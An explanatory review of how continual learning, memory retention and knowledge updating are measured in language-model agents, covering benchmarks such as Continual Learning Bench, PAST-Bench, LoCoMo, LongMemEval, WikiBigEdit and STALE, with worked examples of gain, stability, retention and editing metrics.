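As of late 2026, the public leaderboard for *Continual Learning Bench* still lists the same 12 systems, so it can't show whether newer models learn better. Some of its figures differ from the paper's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full history and Claude Code now share the top gain at 24.1%, and GPT-5.4 with a notepad has risen from 7.8% to 15.6%. The leaderboard includes no explanation for these changes, and they are a good reason not to read much into small gaps between systems.

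### How reliable is the baseline?

Gain is a difference between two scores, so an error in either affects it. *Continual Learning Bench* averages five stateful runs for nearly every system but runs the stateless baseline only once per task. The paper justifies the single run by noting that problem order can't affect a system that forgets everything between problems, but a language model can still answer the same problem differently from one run to the next. The published margins of error leave out this variation, so they are probably too narrow.

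In bug fixing with GPT-5.4, ACE scored 11.6 out of 19 and Mem0 scored 11.1, but Mem0's gain was nearly twice as large (3.0 against 1.6) because its stateless score was 8.1 and ACE's was 10.0. We can't tell from a single baseline run whether the two harnesses really perform differently without memory or one had a lucky run.

In a more extreme case, from disease forecasting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of the 12 systems but also the lowest final score. Its stateless score was −1.58, compared with +0.58 for the same model in the full-history set-up. Neither set-up had any earlier experience to draw on in the stateless runs, so much of the notepad's gain may come from an unusually low baseline.

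*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) averages five stateless runs and uses that average as the baseline for every learning method on the same model and task stream. Averaging reduces noise, and sharing the baseline prevents one method from outranking another only because its baseline happened to be lower. The drawback is that a harness's other advantages also count as gains from learning. Better instructions, for example, would raise its score with or without memory. Running each system's own stateless baseline several times would avoid both the noise and the misattributed gains, but it would require more runs.

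### Splitting gain into stability and plasticity

Two systems can have the same gain for different reasons. One may carry useful knowledge through a change such as the migration, while the other relearns quickly afterwards. The stability and plasticity scores in *Continual Learning Bench* separate these cases. Stability comes from the first problem in each variant of a task (the boundary set $B$), and plasticity from the rest (the set $W$). If $f_B$ and $f_W$ are the shares of problems in each set, then

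$$\hat g_{\text{stability}} = f_B\,\frac{\bar r_B^{\text{stateful}} - \bar r_B^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\text{stateless}}}, \qquad \hat g_{\text{plasticity}} = f_W\,\frac{\bar r_W^{\text{stateful}} - \bar r_W^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\text{stateless}}}$$

The two parts add up to the normalised gain. At a boundary, the system can use only older experience, while within a variant it has had at least one chance to learn about the new conditions.

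The database task has two variants of 20 questions each. Suppose headroom is 0.50 and experience adds 0.20 on every question except the two at the boundaries. On question 1 it adds nothing, because the agent has none yet. On question 21, just after the migration, an outdated note lowers the agent's score by 0.40. The average gain at the boundaries is −0.20, so stability is (2/40) × (−0.20/0.50) = −2%. Plasticity is (38/40) × (0.20/0.50) = 38%, and the total is 36%.

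The serious mistake after the migration barely affects the scores, because only one question in 20 is at a boundary. If the agent used the same outdated note again on question 30, the loss would reduce plasticity instead, though the cause was the same. The stability figure is also based on few problems.

Subject to that caution, the systems differed in stability and plasticity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability. Full history and Claude Code relied more on plasticity, while ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history showed almost no stability.

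The transcripts help explain these numbers. In sales forecasting, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. A year later it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. It had let the latest score override its longer view of the market. In disease forecasting, another agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but the dataset lacked the variables that defined 28 of them. Although the agent had seen those variables in earlier studies, it dismissed the groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimate. The paper calls this a failure of plasticity, but it could equally be a failure of retention, since the agent did not act on something it had already seen.

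### The Continual Learning Exam has no stateless control

*Continual Learning Exam* tests longer and more varied work, but it can't separate learning from existing ability in the same way. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 job roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to unlock the next. In one task, a chip company uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes that affect the company's chips, then uses that list to explain a faulty counter. In later levels, it adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the design's security and writes a notice for customers.

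A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items per level. Levels the agent never reaches count as failed. The agent's harness can keep notes and skills from one task to the next.

Each of 17 agent configurations took the whole exam under two sets of rules. In Trial 1, the agent had one submission per level and received no diagnostic feedback. In Trial 2, an agent that failed was told which checklist category it had failed and could revise its work once. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of levels in Trial 1 and 47.7% in Trial 2. In Trial 2, it completed all five levels in only 28 of the 120 tasks.

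The median improvement between the trials was 5.3 percentage points. This figure combines the effects of feedback and a second attempt. An agent with no memory of earlier tasks could have achieved it, because the feedback is still in the context window when the agent revises its work. One revision can also add several levels to the total, because passing a level unlocks the next. An agent that fixes a mistake at level 1 and then passes levels 2 and 3 at the first attempt gains three levels.

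Some of the improvement could still come from retained lessons. An agent that learns from feedback on one task to check its units might avoid a unit error 50 tasks later. The two trials can't isolate that benefit because the harness keeps its state in both, with no stateless version for comparison. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges this and describes the missing experiment, which would reset the harness before each task and keep the model, feedback and budgets the same.

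Such a reset would measure what agents carry between tasks, but not what they carry between levels of the same task. The exam's design also allows researchers to test the second. They can start an agent at level 3, for example, with the necessary files from levels 1 and 2 already in place, and compare it with an agent that worked through those levels. The comparison would show whether doing the earlier work taught the agent anything beyond what the files contain.

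Pass rates can also rise across a task's levels without any learning. In Trial 1, the median system passed level 2 in 50% of the tasks where it had passed level 1, and level 5 in 75% of the tasks where it had passed level 4. But the tasks that remain by level 5 are the ones that suited the agent from the start. According to the paper, the rising rates reflect both this selection and any benefit from experience.

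With the same six models, the Hermes-Agent harness passed 9.6 percentage points more of the levels than the OpenClaw harness in Trial 1 and 11.4 points more in Trial 2. Hermes-Agent may retain lessons better, or it may be better at the work itself. Newer models did not always do better. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed fewer levels than Gemini 3.7 Flash in both trials.

### Switching memory on and off

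A positive gain over a stateless control does not show what caused it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that a stateful run may combine conversation history, tool state and external memory, any of which could have helped. It recommends two further comparisons. One gives the agent its full history as plain text, to test whether a memory system adds anything beyond more text. The other gives the agent a fixed collection of documents to search, to test whether accumulating experience adds anything beyond a reference source.

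Whether memory appears to help can depend on the baseline and the tasks. *SCLATE* (2026), a platform for training and testing agents that learn over time, compared ten combinations of harness and memory system across ten models. Every memory set-up beat its harness with no memory. But adding a memory system to the harness's own notes and skills lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. One model also recovered rules from earlier sessions with memory switched off, by using a tool that the others rarely called. Such a leak raises the no-memory score and makes the gain from memory look smaller than it is. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites a benchmark in which harm from memory appeared only when researchers controlled how much earlier tasks could help with later ones.

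*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) narrows down the cause by clearing the context window between sessions, so anything an agent carries forward must pass through saved memories, skills, files or searchable session records. Continual Learning Bench, by contrast, counts an agent that keeps its whole conversation as stateful. PAST-Bench has 204 sessions in 26 scenarios. In a typical scenario, an early session reveals a rule or procedure and a later one requires it without repeating it. The benchmark runs the later sessions with and without access to the saved material, keeping the prompt, tools, grader and random seed the same.

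Xue and colleagues also added control sessions to test other explanations. Some remove the earlier information, to check whether the agent can succeed without it. Others supply distracting information, outdated memories or the wrong skill. They accept a gap between the two conditions as evidence of learning only if it is larger than these alternatives could explain.

The results below are averages over three runs with the Hermes harness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

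| Model | Memory off | Memory on | Gap: recalling facts | Gap: reusing procedures | Gap: finding information | Gap: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.36 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.73 | +0.33 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.18 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.12 |

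Memory helped all four models, but much more with recalling facts than with reusing procedures. For the column on finding information, the researchers put the relevant material into memory before the scenario began, so the gap there shows whether an agent looks things up at the right time, not whether it learned them from experience.

On PAST-Bench, dividing GLM-5.1's overall gap by its headroom gives about 40%. The best result on Continual Learning Bench is much lower, but the two figures aren't comparable because PAST-Bench usually gives the agent the rule or procedure it will need later, whereas on Continual Learning Bench the agent has to work out the structure itself.

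Xue and colleagues also checked whether agents had succeeded for the right reason. They searched each run's records for evidence that the agent had saved the relevant information, retrieved it and revised it when necessary, and combined this evidence into a score. The harnesses Hermes and nanobot had the same average gap of 0.13, but Hermes had an evidence score of 0.64 and nanobot 0.57. The researchers then built a modified harness, Hermes+, which raised the evidence score to 0.73 and the gap to 0.15. The increase in the gap is smaller than the variation between runs, so the evidence that Hermes+ improved overall results is weaker than the evidence that it changed how agents used their memory.

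## How is memory retention measured?

In many retention tests, a system receives a long history and then answers questions about it. These tests measure only the recall of facts. On PAST-Bench, memory helped agents much more with recalling facts than with reusing procedures.

### Recall tests over long histories

LoCoMo tests memory of long conversations between two people. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built. Two language model agents played the speakers, each with a persona and a timeline of up to 25 causally linked events over 6 to 12 months. For example, one speaker gets a dog and later arranges a playdate with a neighbour's dog. Human annotators then corrected contradictions in the conversations.

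The version that researchers now use has 10 conversations, averaging about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, according to *The Sleeping Agent* (2026). Some of its 1,986 questions require a single detail, while others require the system to combine sessions, work out dates or add general knowledge. The remaining 446 are adversarial questions, where the system should answer that the information isn't available. A system that remembered nothing and always gave this answer would get all 446 right, or 22% of the 1,986 questions. *The Sleeping Agent* leaves them out because their scoring rewards deleting content. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) also excludes them and keeps the other 1,540, so newer scores are often not comparable with the original overall scores.

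In the 2024 tests, longer contexts and retrieval improved models' answers by 22% to 66%. The models still scored 56% below people overall and 73% below them on questions about time. Long-context models often attributed an event to the wrong speaker.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead tests memory of conversations between a user and an assistant. A language model wrote background stories about imaginary users and proposed questions, which human experts filtered and rewrote. The experts split each answer into pieces of evidence, which simulated users mentioned indirectly in chat sessions. For instance, a user with a new car might ask for help with insurance rather than announce the purchase. The researchers hid these sessions among unrelated chats.

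The resulting 500 questions cover details from one session, facts spread over several sessions, dates, changes in the user's life, and things the user never mentioned. Each question comes with a history of about 115,000 tokens in the standard version and about 1.5 million in a longer version.

In August 2024, human annotators typed short histories of three to six sessions into two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, and asked 97 of the questions in a new session. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chat went on, while Coze often failed to record facts the user mentioned indirectly. Both did much worse than GPT-4o reading the same histories directly.

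The table compares these results with scores reported in 2026. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) gives the figures for Mastra's memory system. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) quotes the score of another system, MAGMA. The Qwen3-30B results come from *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*.

| Test | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, short histories (2024) | GPT-4o reads the history | 91.8% |
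| | ChatGPT's memory, GPT-4o | 57.7% |
| | Coze's memory, GPT-4o | 33.0% |
| LongMemEval, standard (2024) | GPT-4o reads only the relevant sessions | 87.0% |
| | GPT-4o reads the full history | 60.6% |
| LongMemEval, standard (reported 2026) | GPT-4o reads the full history | 60.2% |
| | GPT-4o with Mastra's memory | 84.2% |
| LongMemEval, 100 selected samples (2026) | Qwen3-30B retrieves up to 2,048 tokens | 44.0% |
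| LoCoMo (quoted 2026) | Full history in context | 48.1% |
| | MAGMA | 70.0% |

With the full history, GPT-4o scored almost the same in both tests. Mastra's system, which compresses the history, raised its score close to the 87.0% it had reached when given only the relevant sessions, a large improvement without changing the model. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Qwen3-30B is a small model, so these scores don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

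Small score differences on LoCoMo mean little because the answer key contains errors. The penfieldlabs audit found 99 wrong answers among the 1,540 questions, so even a perfect system would score only about 93.6%. One answer names a Ferrari model that appears nowhere in the conversation. GPT-4o-mini, which commonly grades the answers, accepted 63% of the deliberately wrong but on-topic answers that the audit gave it. It rejected most answers with wrong names and dates but accepted vague ones. The audit is a blog post without peer review, though its data and scripts are public.

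Researchers also grade the same questions differently. *MemMachine* (2026) grades answers with GPT-4o-mini, *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.5, and *MedMemoryBench* (2026) counts an answer as correct if its words overlap enough with the reference answer. Some questions test reasoning as much as memory. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) gives an example where the system has to infer the expected answer, "Middle-class or wealthy".

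### From recall to action

A recall question tells the system what to look for, but people at work usually don't. A coding assistant that was given a changelog rule in January has to apply it when preparing a release in March, without being reminded.

LoCoMo-Plus, an extension of LoCoMo, includes questions of this kind. In an example that penfieldlabs describes, a user mentions adopting a rescue dog and later asks what pet food to buy. The two messages share few words, so a search for similar wording could miss the connection. Some LongMemEval questions also require the assistant to use a stated preference to personalise its answer.

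An agent shouldn't act on every memory it finds. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a relevant memory may be outdated or apply only to a different situation. For example, if the changelog rule covers only public releases, the assistant should ignore it for an internal test build.

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* introduces MemoryArena, a benchmark in which agents acquire memories while acting and need them for later tasks. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists MemoryArena, but not LoCoMo, as covering such tasks.

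### Four stages of retention

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* breaks retention into four stages:

- **Preservation:** the memory survives in storage.
- **Access:** the memory reaches the model when it has to make a decision.
- **Use:** the model takes the memory into account.
- **Effect:** the memory improves the result.

For the changelog rule, the note must still be in the file in March, and the harness must load it when the assistant prepares the release. The assistant must then write the entry in the right format, and the release must turn out better than it would have without the note.

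Suppose the assistant has learned 1,000 lessons. In this invented example, each rate applies only to the memories that passed the stage before it:

| Stage | Rate | Memories left | Test that locates a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | 95% | 950 | Look for the lesson in the stored notes |
| Access | 80% | 760 | Check whether the note was in the context window at the decision |
| Use | 70% | 532 | With the note in context, alter it and see whether the agent's choice changes |
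| Effect | 90% | 479 | Run the same task with and without the memory and compare the results |

A retrieval test stops after the access stage, so its score is 76% (0.95 × 0.80), but only 48% of the memories improve the outcome (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90). The largest loss is at the use stage, where the assistant retrieves 228 correct notes but doesn't use them, which a better search engine would not fix.

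The final rate also doesn't show how the other 53 memories failed. Some may have made no difference, while others may have made the result worse. A report should count harmful uses separately, because the harm from a few bad releases could outweigh the benefit of many slightly better ones.

Published tests can separate some of these stages. Wu and colleagues labelled where the evidence for each answer appears, so a tester can check whether a memory system retrieved it. *Eywa* (2026) saves the retrieved text with each answer and grade, which lets researchers tell whether an answer was wrong because the memory was missing or because the system misread it.

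Even when GPT-4o saw only the relevant sessions, it answered 13% of LongMemEval's questions incorrectly. When it took notes on the same sessions before answering, its score rose from 87.0% to 92.4%, so the gain came from using the evidence better.

Another approach is to hold some stages constant. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* compares two memory systems, QEMem and NEMORI, with identical stores, so preservation can't explain any difference between them. Agent Memory Leaderboard (2026) lets each system store and retrieve memories but uses the same model to write the answers, so differences in score should come mostly from preservation and access.

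*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that the least reliable stage limits overall retention. In the example, raising the use rate from 70% to 80% would lift the final figure from 48% to 55%. Preserving every memory would lift it only to 50% if the other rates stayed the same. But a fuller store gives the search more notes to choose from, which could lower the access rate. If keeping everything lowered access from 80% to 75%, the final figure would fall to 47%.

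### Retention after a delay and after interference

A lesson that works today may stop working next month. To measure this, testers need the gain from a memory at two points in time. The gain is the difference between stateful and stateless scores, as in the previous section. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* divides the later gain by the initial one:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{\Delta_i(d,m)}{\Delta_i^0}$$

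Here $\Delta_i^0$ is the gain on ability $i$ immediately after learning, and $\Delta_i(d,m)$ is the gain after a delay $d$ and an amount $m$ of intervening material.

Suppose the assistant formats 90% of changelog entries correctly just after learning the rule, compared with 50% without it, a gain of 40 points. A month and 200 notes later, it scores 75% with its memory and still 50% without it. The gain is now 25 points, so the assistant has retained 62.5% of the original gain.

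Testers need to measure the stateless score again each time. If the later entries were easier and the assistant scored 60% on them without memory, the gain would be only 15 points, or 37.5% of the original gain. The ratio has no useful meaning if the initial gain was zero or negative, because the agent had no benefit to retain. It is also unreliable when the initial gain is small, because a little noise can change it greatly.

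Delay and interference need separate tests. One copy of the assistant could wait a month without new notes, while another takes in 200 notes on the first day. For an agent with fixed weights and a plain notes file, waiting alone should change nothing, so any loss would probably come from the new notes. Other systems let memories fade, such as MemoryBank, which weakens memories it rarely uses, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*.

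The kind of new material matters as well as the amount. Two hundred notes about other release formats would interfere with the changelog rule much more than 200 notes about database queries. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* therefore recommends reporting how many updates came in between, how similar they were to the original lesson, and whether they conflicted with it. Delay can be measured in days, turns or tokens, depending on the system.

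LongMemEval covers only part of this. Its extra chats test how well a system finds evidence among unrelated material, but Wu and colleagues chose them to avoid conflicts with that evidence. The dates in the history also don't create a real delay, because a system can process months of dated sessions in one run. The coding track of Agent Memory Leaderboard comes closer to testing interference, because agents attempt 150 tasks under both relevant and noisy memory conditions.

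Repeated testing can affect the result too. If the assistant saves a new note each time a tester checks the changelog rule, the test refreshes the memory it is supposed to measure. Testers can avoid this by blocking new notes during each check, or by testing a copy of the agent and discarding the copy afterward.

### Ruling out a longer context

A LoCoMo conversation would fit in a million-token context window about 60 times, and the standard LongMemEval history about eight times. A model could therefore reread everything before each answer, without having stored anything. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes the same problem in other long tasks that never require an agent to write to a persistent store.

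Researchers can prevent a model from rereading the whole history in its context window by using a history that doesn't fit, such as LongMemEval's 1.5-million-token version, or by clearing the context between sessions, as PAST-Bench does. They can also compare a memory system with the full history in context, but they need to control how much text the model reads for each answer.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports an experiment in which Qwen3-30B answered LongMemEval questions by searching a stored history. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 44% when it could read 2,048 tokens of search results instead of 512. The stored history was the same, so the improvement came from reading more of it.

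On LoCoMo, the same increase in reading added 3.82 points when the store held the full history, but only 0.89 points when it held one-eighth of it. Reading more helps less when the store may no longer contain the answer. A memory system that reads four times as much as another could therefore score higher on retention without storing information any better.

### Memory for tasks and memory for people

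System memory holds an assistant's experience from tasks, such as the changelog rule, while personal memory holds information about the user, such as a developer's preference for short explanations. Researchers usually test the two separately, although a working assistant needs both in the same conversation.

*Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* introduces AgentMemoryBench, whose five test modes measure improvement, retention, forgetting, generalisation and how agents resolve conflicting knowledge. The tasks include coding with tools, acting in simulated physical environments, using websites and holding long conversations. The benchmark can mix these tasks in one stream instead of presenting each kind in a separate block.

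The comparisons showed weaknesses in designs that use a single memory for everything. For example, a search for "release notes" might return a developer's preference for short answers ahead of the changelog rule, and the assistant might then leave out required details. The paper's system, MEMs, keeps the two kinds of memory in separate stores and uses a small trigger to decide which to read or update. This adds a point of failure, because the assistant can't access a preserved memory if the trigger chooses the wrong store.

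### Context, external memory and weights

Tests of the three places for storing lessons seldom use the same tasks or computing budgets, so their scores don't give a reliable ranking. The tests do show different ways that retention can fail.

When the history is kept in the context window, the main risk is that the model overlooks part of it. Adding unrelated sessions to the relevant ones lowered GPT-4o's score on LongMemEval by 26 points. In LoCoMo scores quoted in 2026, reading the full history did much worse than using MAGMA's external memory. But on Continual Learning Bench, also from 2026, keeping the full history did better than most dedicated memory systems. The two results may differ because of newer models, or because of tasks where a summary can easily drop a useful detail.

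The clearest evidence for external memory comes from PAST-Bench, where saved material helped all four models after the benchmark cleared their context. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites a finding that adding and removing memories can lower performance on earlier tasks even when the model's weights stay fixed, and repeated rewriting can also make memories less useful. In 2025, *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* tested long-context agents and agents with external memory on MemoryAgentBench, and found that existing systems did well on some tasks but struggled with others.

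The 2025 MIT experiment, in which a small model updated its weights by training on its own notes, is evidence that the model gained an ability. To show that the model retained it, researchers would have to test the same ability again after further updates.

A later paper, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, cites research in which performance improved at first but then progressively collapsed as a model was repeatedly trained on experience. General principles seemed to survive repeated updates better than records of specific episodes.

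A lesson can also remain in the weights without the model being able to access it. In the experiment by Qiu, Tang and colleagues, the model could use an apparently lost skill again once the researchers named it. In terms of the four stages, much of the skill was preserved, but the model failed at access. Testers have to check for this by trying different prompts and comparing the results with those of the model before the update, since they can't search the weights like a database.

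## How is knowledge updating measured?

Updating a fact is harder than adding one, because adding the new fact leaves the old one in place. When a firm changes its chief executive, an assistant has to stop giving the old name, change the answers that depended on it, and leave its other knowledge about the firm unchanged.

Suppose an assistant believes that Ines Berg runs Alder Foods, an invented company, and then learns that Tom Reyes has replaced her. Five questions test the update:

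| Question | Right answer before | Right answer after | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the chief executive of Alder Foods? | Berg | Reyes | Efficacy |
| Who runs Alder Foods these days? | Berg | Reyes | Generality |
| Where did Alder's chief executive go to university? | Oslo | Leeds | Portability |
| Who is Alder's finance director? | Lind | Lind | Locality |
| Who was chief executive before the current one? | Moe | Berg | None of the usual four |

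The four named measures come from research on knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the direct question. Generality extends this to paraphrases, and portability to questions whose answers depend on the new fact. Locality is the share of unrelated questions that the model answers as it did before. For $N$ edits,

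$$\text{efficacy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[M'(q_i)=a_i^{*}\right], \qquad \text{locality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[M'(u_i)=M(u_i)\right]$$

where $M$ and $M'$ are the model before and after editing, $q_i$ is the direct question, $a_i^{*}$ is the new answer and $u_i$ is an unrelated question. The bold 1 counts 1 when the equation in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Locality uses the old model's answer as its standard, so if the model was wrong about the finance director before the edit, it should be wrong in the same way afterwards.

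Papers use different names for these measures. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls efficacy "reliability" and locality "specificity", and its "generality" covers both paraphrases and dependent questions. Combining paraphrases and dependent questions in one score can hide a serious weakness, as can averaging all the measures. An editing method that scores 95% on efficacy, 80% on generality, 30% on portability and 90% on locality averages 74%, but at most 30% of its edits can succeed on all four.

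The question about the previous chief executive needs a separate test because its answer becomes "Berg" when the answer to the direct question changes from "Berg" to "Reyes". An assistant that replaced "Berg" with "Reyes" throughout its notes would pass the direct question but lose the record that Berg had held the job.

### Editing facts in the weights

The CounterFact benchmark (2022) made it standard to test a model on the direct question, paraphrases and neighbouring facts. Its roughly 20,000 edits are invented, so a model can't already know the new answers. MQuAKE (2023) added multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts, like the one about the chief executive's university. RippleEdits (2023) tested a wider range of consequences, including related facts that should stay the same.

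Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) used real edits instead of invented ones in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They compared successive copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 question-answer pairs. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, also includes rephrased questions, questions in the voice of a character such as a pirate, unrelated questions and multi-hop questions.

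Five models with about 7 or 8 billion weights each received the edits in order. Three methods that rewrite selected weights (ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT) collapsed within a few hundred edits. WISE, which stores its edited weights separately, lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to its starting level within 10,000 edits. Ordinary training with low-rank adapters did better than these specialised methods for about 100,000 edits and then declined. Blending each new adapter with the earlier ones kept this training effective through the last edit.

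Retrieval did best overall. Thede and colleagues stored the new questions and answers outside the model and supplied the two closest matches with each question. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the original questions, 78.64% on rephrased ones and 66.16% on those written in character. But on multi-hop questions, retrieval was barely more accurate than the unedited models. The search found both necessary facts only 10% of the time, and even then the models often failed to combine them. Retrieval also took up to twice as long per answer.

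WikiBigEdit tests adding knowledge as well as updating it, because its edits include both facts that were new to Wikidata and facts that had changed. The models initially couldn't answer 82% of the questions. For many edits they may have had no old answer to replace, so the scores probably make updating look easier than it is.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) shows that how edits are applied matters as well as their number. MEMIT and a newer method, AlphaEdit, both failed after 2,000 edits made one at a time to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but editing in a single batch still worked at 10,000 edits. A deployed assistant can't wait for a batch of that size, because it needs the update about Reyes when he starts the job.

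Newer methods keep working through more edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores edits in a conditional memory and reports high efficacy through 5,000 edits in batches of 100. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tests its method on as many as 2 million edits and attributes the method's robustness to explicit stabilisation. Several older editors fell to near zero on one of the models it tested. Early collapse therefore depends on the method and is not inevitable when weights are changed.

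Portability may also be improving. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) introduces each new fact through a story and trains the model to reason from it. After five successive batches of MQuAKE edits, portability on the earlier batches had fallen only modestly. But in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a simple retrieval baseline outperformed every weight-editing method in all the conditions they tested.

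### Contradictions in an agent's memory

External memory can keep old information after new information is added. Berg's record and Reyes's can both stay there indefinitely, so the agent has to work out which one to use.

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* introduces MemoryAgentBench, which divides memory into four competencies. Accurate retrieval is finding the right passage, test-time learning is picking up a new skill from examples, and long-range understanding is drawing on a whole history. The fourth, selective forgetting, is revising or discarding information when later information contradicts it. Despite its name, selective forgetting is a measure of knowledge updating rather than lost ability.

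The benchmark tests selective forgetting with FactConsolidation. The agent reads a long list of numbered facts built from MQuAKE's edits and is told that higher numbers are newer. A later fact may contradict an earlier one. *MoM* (2026) counted 455 facts in the shortest list it used and 18,332 in the longest, with later entries overwriting 55–63% of the distinct facts. Single-hop questions ask for one current fact, and multi-hop questions require several.

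Early scores were low, especially on multi-hop questions. The length of the list caused much of the difficulty. The reasoning model o4-mini answered 80% of multi-hop questions correctly with a 6,000-token list but only 14% with a 32,000-token list.

Two later papers raised the scores by splitting the work into steps. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, first had the model list every retrieved fact that matched the question, then picked the one with the highest number. With GPT-4o-mini and the longest list, this raised single-hop accuracy from 61% to 82% on the same retrieved evidence. At that length, accuracy was the same whether the model or ordinary code picked the fact. The model could evidently compare numbers, but it did worse when it had to find the facts, ignore what it knew from training and choose the newest all at once.

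Multi-hop questions are also difficult because a search can miss one of the records needed. A search for "Alder's chief executive" and "university" could find Reyes's appointment but miss the record of his university, which doesn't mention Alder Foods and may be years older. The system in *Contract Memory Compiler* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) works out the current facts first and then follows the links between them, from Alder to Reyes to Leeds. It answered 78.25% of multi-hop questions correctly across all list lengths. When it instead chose the records using the old values and updated them afterwards, accuracy was 21.5%.

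These are the scores on the longest list, of about 262,000 tokens:

| System | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, history in context | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, as much history as fits in context | 60% | 5% |
| HippoRAG-v2, with GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 5% |
| Mem0, with GPT-4o-mini | 18% | 2% |
| Zep, with GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 3% |
| Reddy and Challaram, with GPT-4o | 93% | 41% |
| Song and colleagues, with HY4-preview | 97.25% (average over all lengths) | 61% |

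The last two systems were built for this kind of task, while the others are general-purpose, so the table is not a ranking of memory systems. Reddy and Challaram also tested their method on 45 knowledge-update questions from LongMemEval, where it got 26 right, compared with 29 for direct answering. The method may help mainly when every fact carries a clear version number.

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* tests selective forgetting with a numbered list of facts in which later entries contradict earlier ones. Few real histories number their facts. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer called selective forgetting a "boutique" task, and the area chair questioned the artificial serial numbers. The invented facts also make some wrong answers hard to interpret. For example, the list first names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage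 of Figaro*, which is true, and later names Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may have failed to update, or it may be relying on its training instead of the list.

### Changes that nobody announces

People don't usually number their facts, and they often don't say when an old one is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such changes, using 400 scenarios, each hidden in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions breaking a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan a bike commute.

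The difficulty depends partly on how the new message relates to the old one. Some new messages concern the same attribute, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. Others, like the broken leg, change one attribute and so undermine a belief about another.

Each scenario has three separate probes:

- **State resolution:** does the user still commute by bike?
- **Premise resistance:** since the user cycles every day, can you draw up a maintenance plan?
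- **Implicit policy adaptation:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

In the results below, the percentage before each slash is for changes to the same attribute, and the percentage after it is for knock-on changes.

| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
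| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised an outdated belief when asked about it directly, but accepted the same belief most of the time when a question assumed it was true. CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues built, checks old memories for conflicts whenever new information arrives. It helped GPT-4o-mini greatly with false premises but less with everyday requests, where Gemini did better without any memory system. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may score higher.

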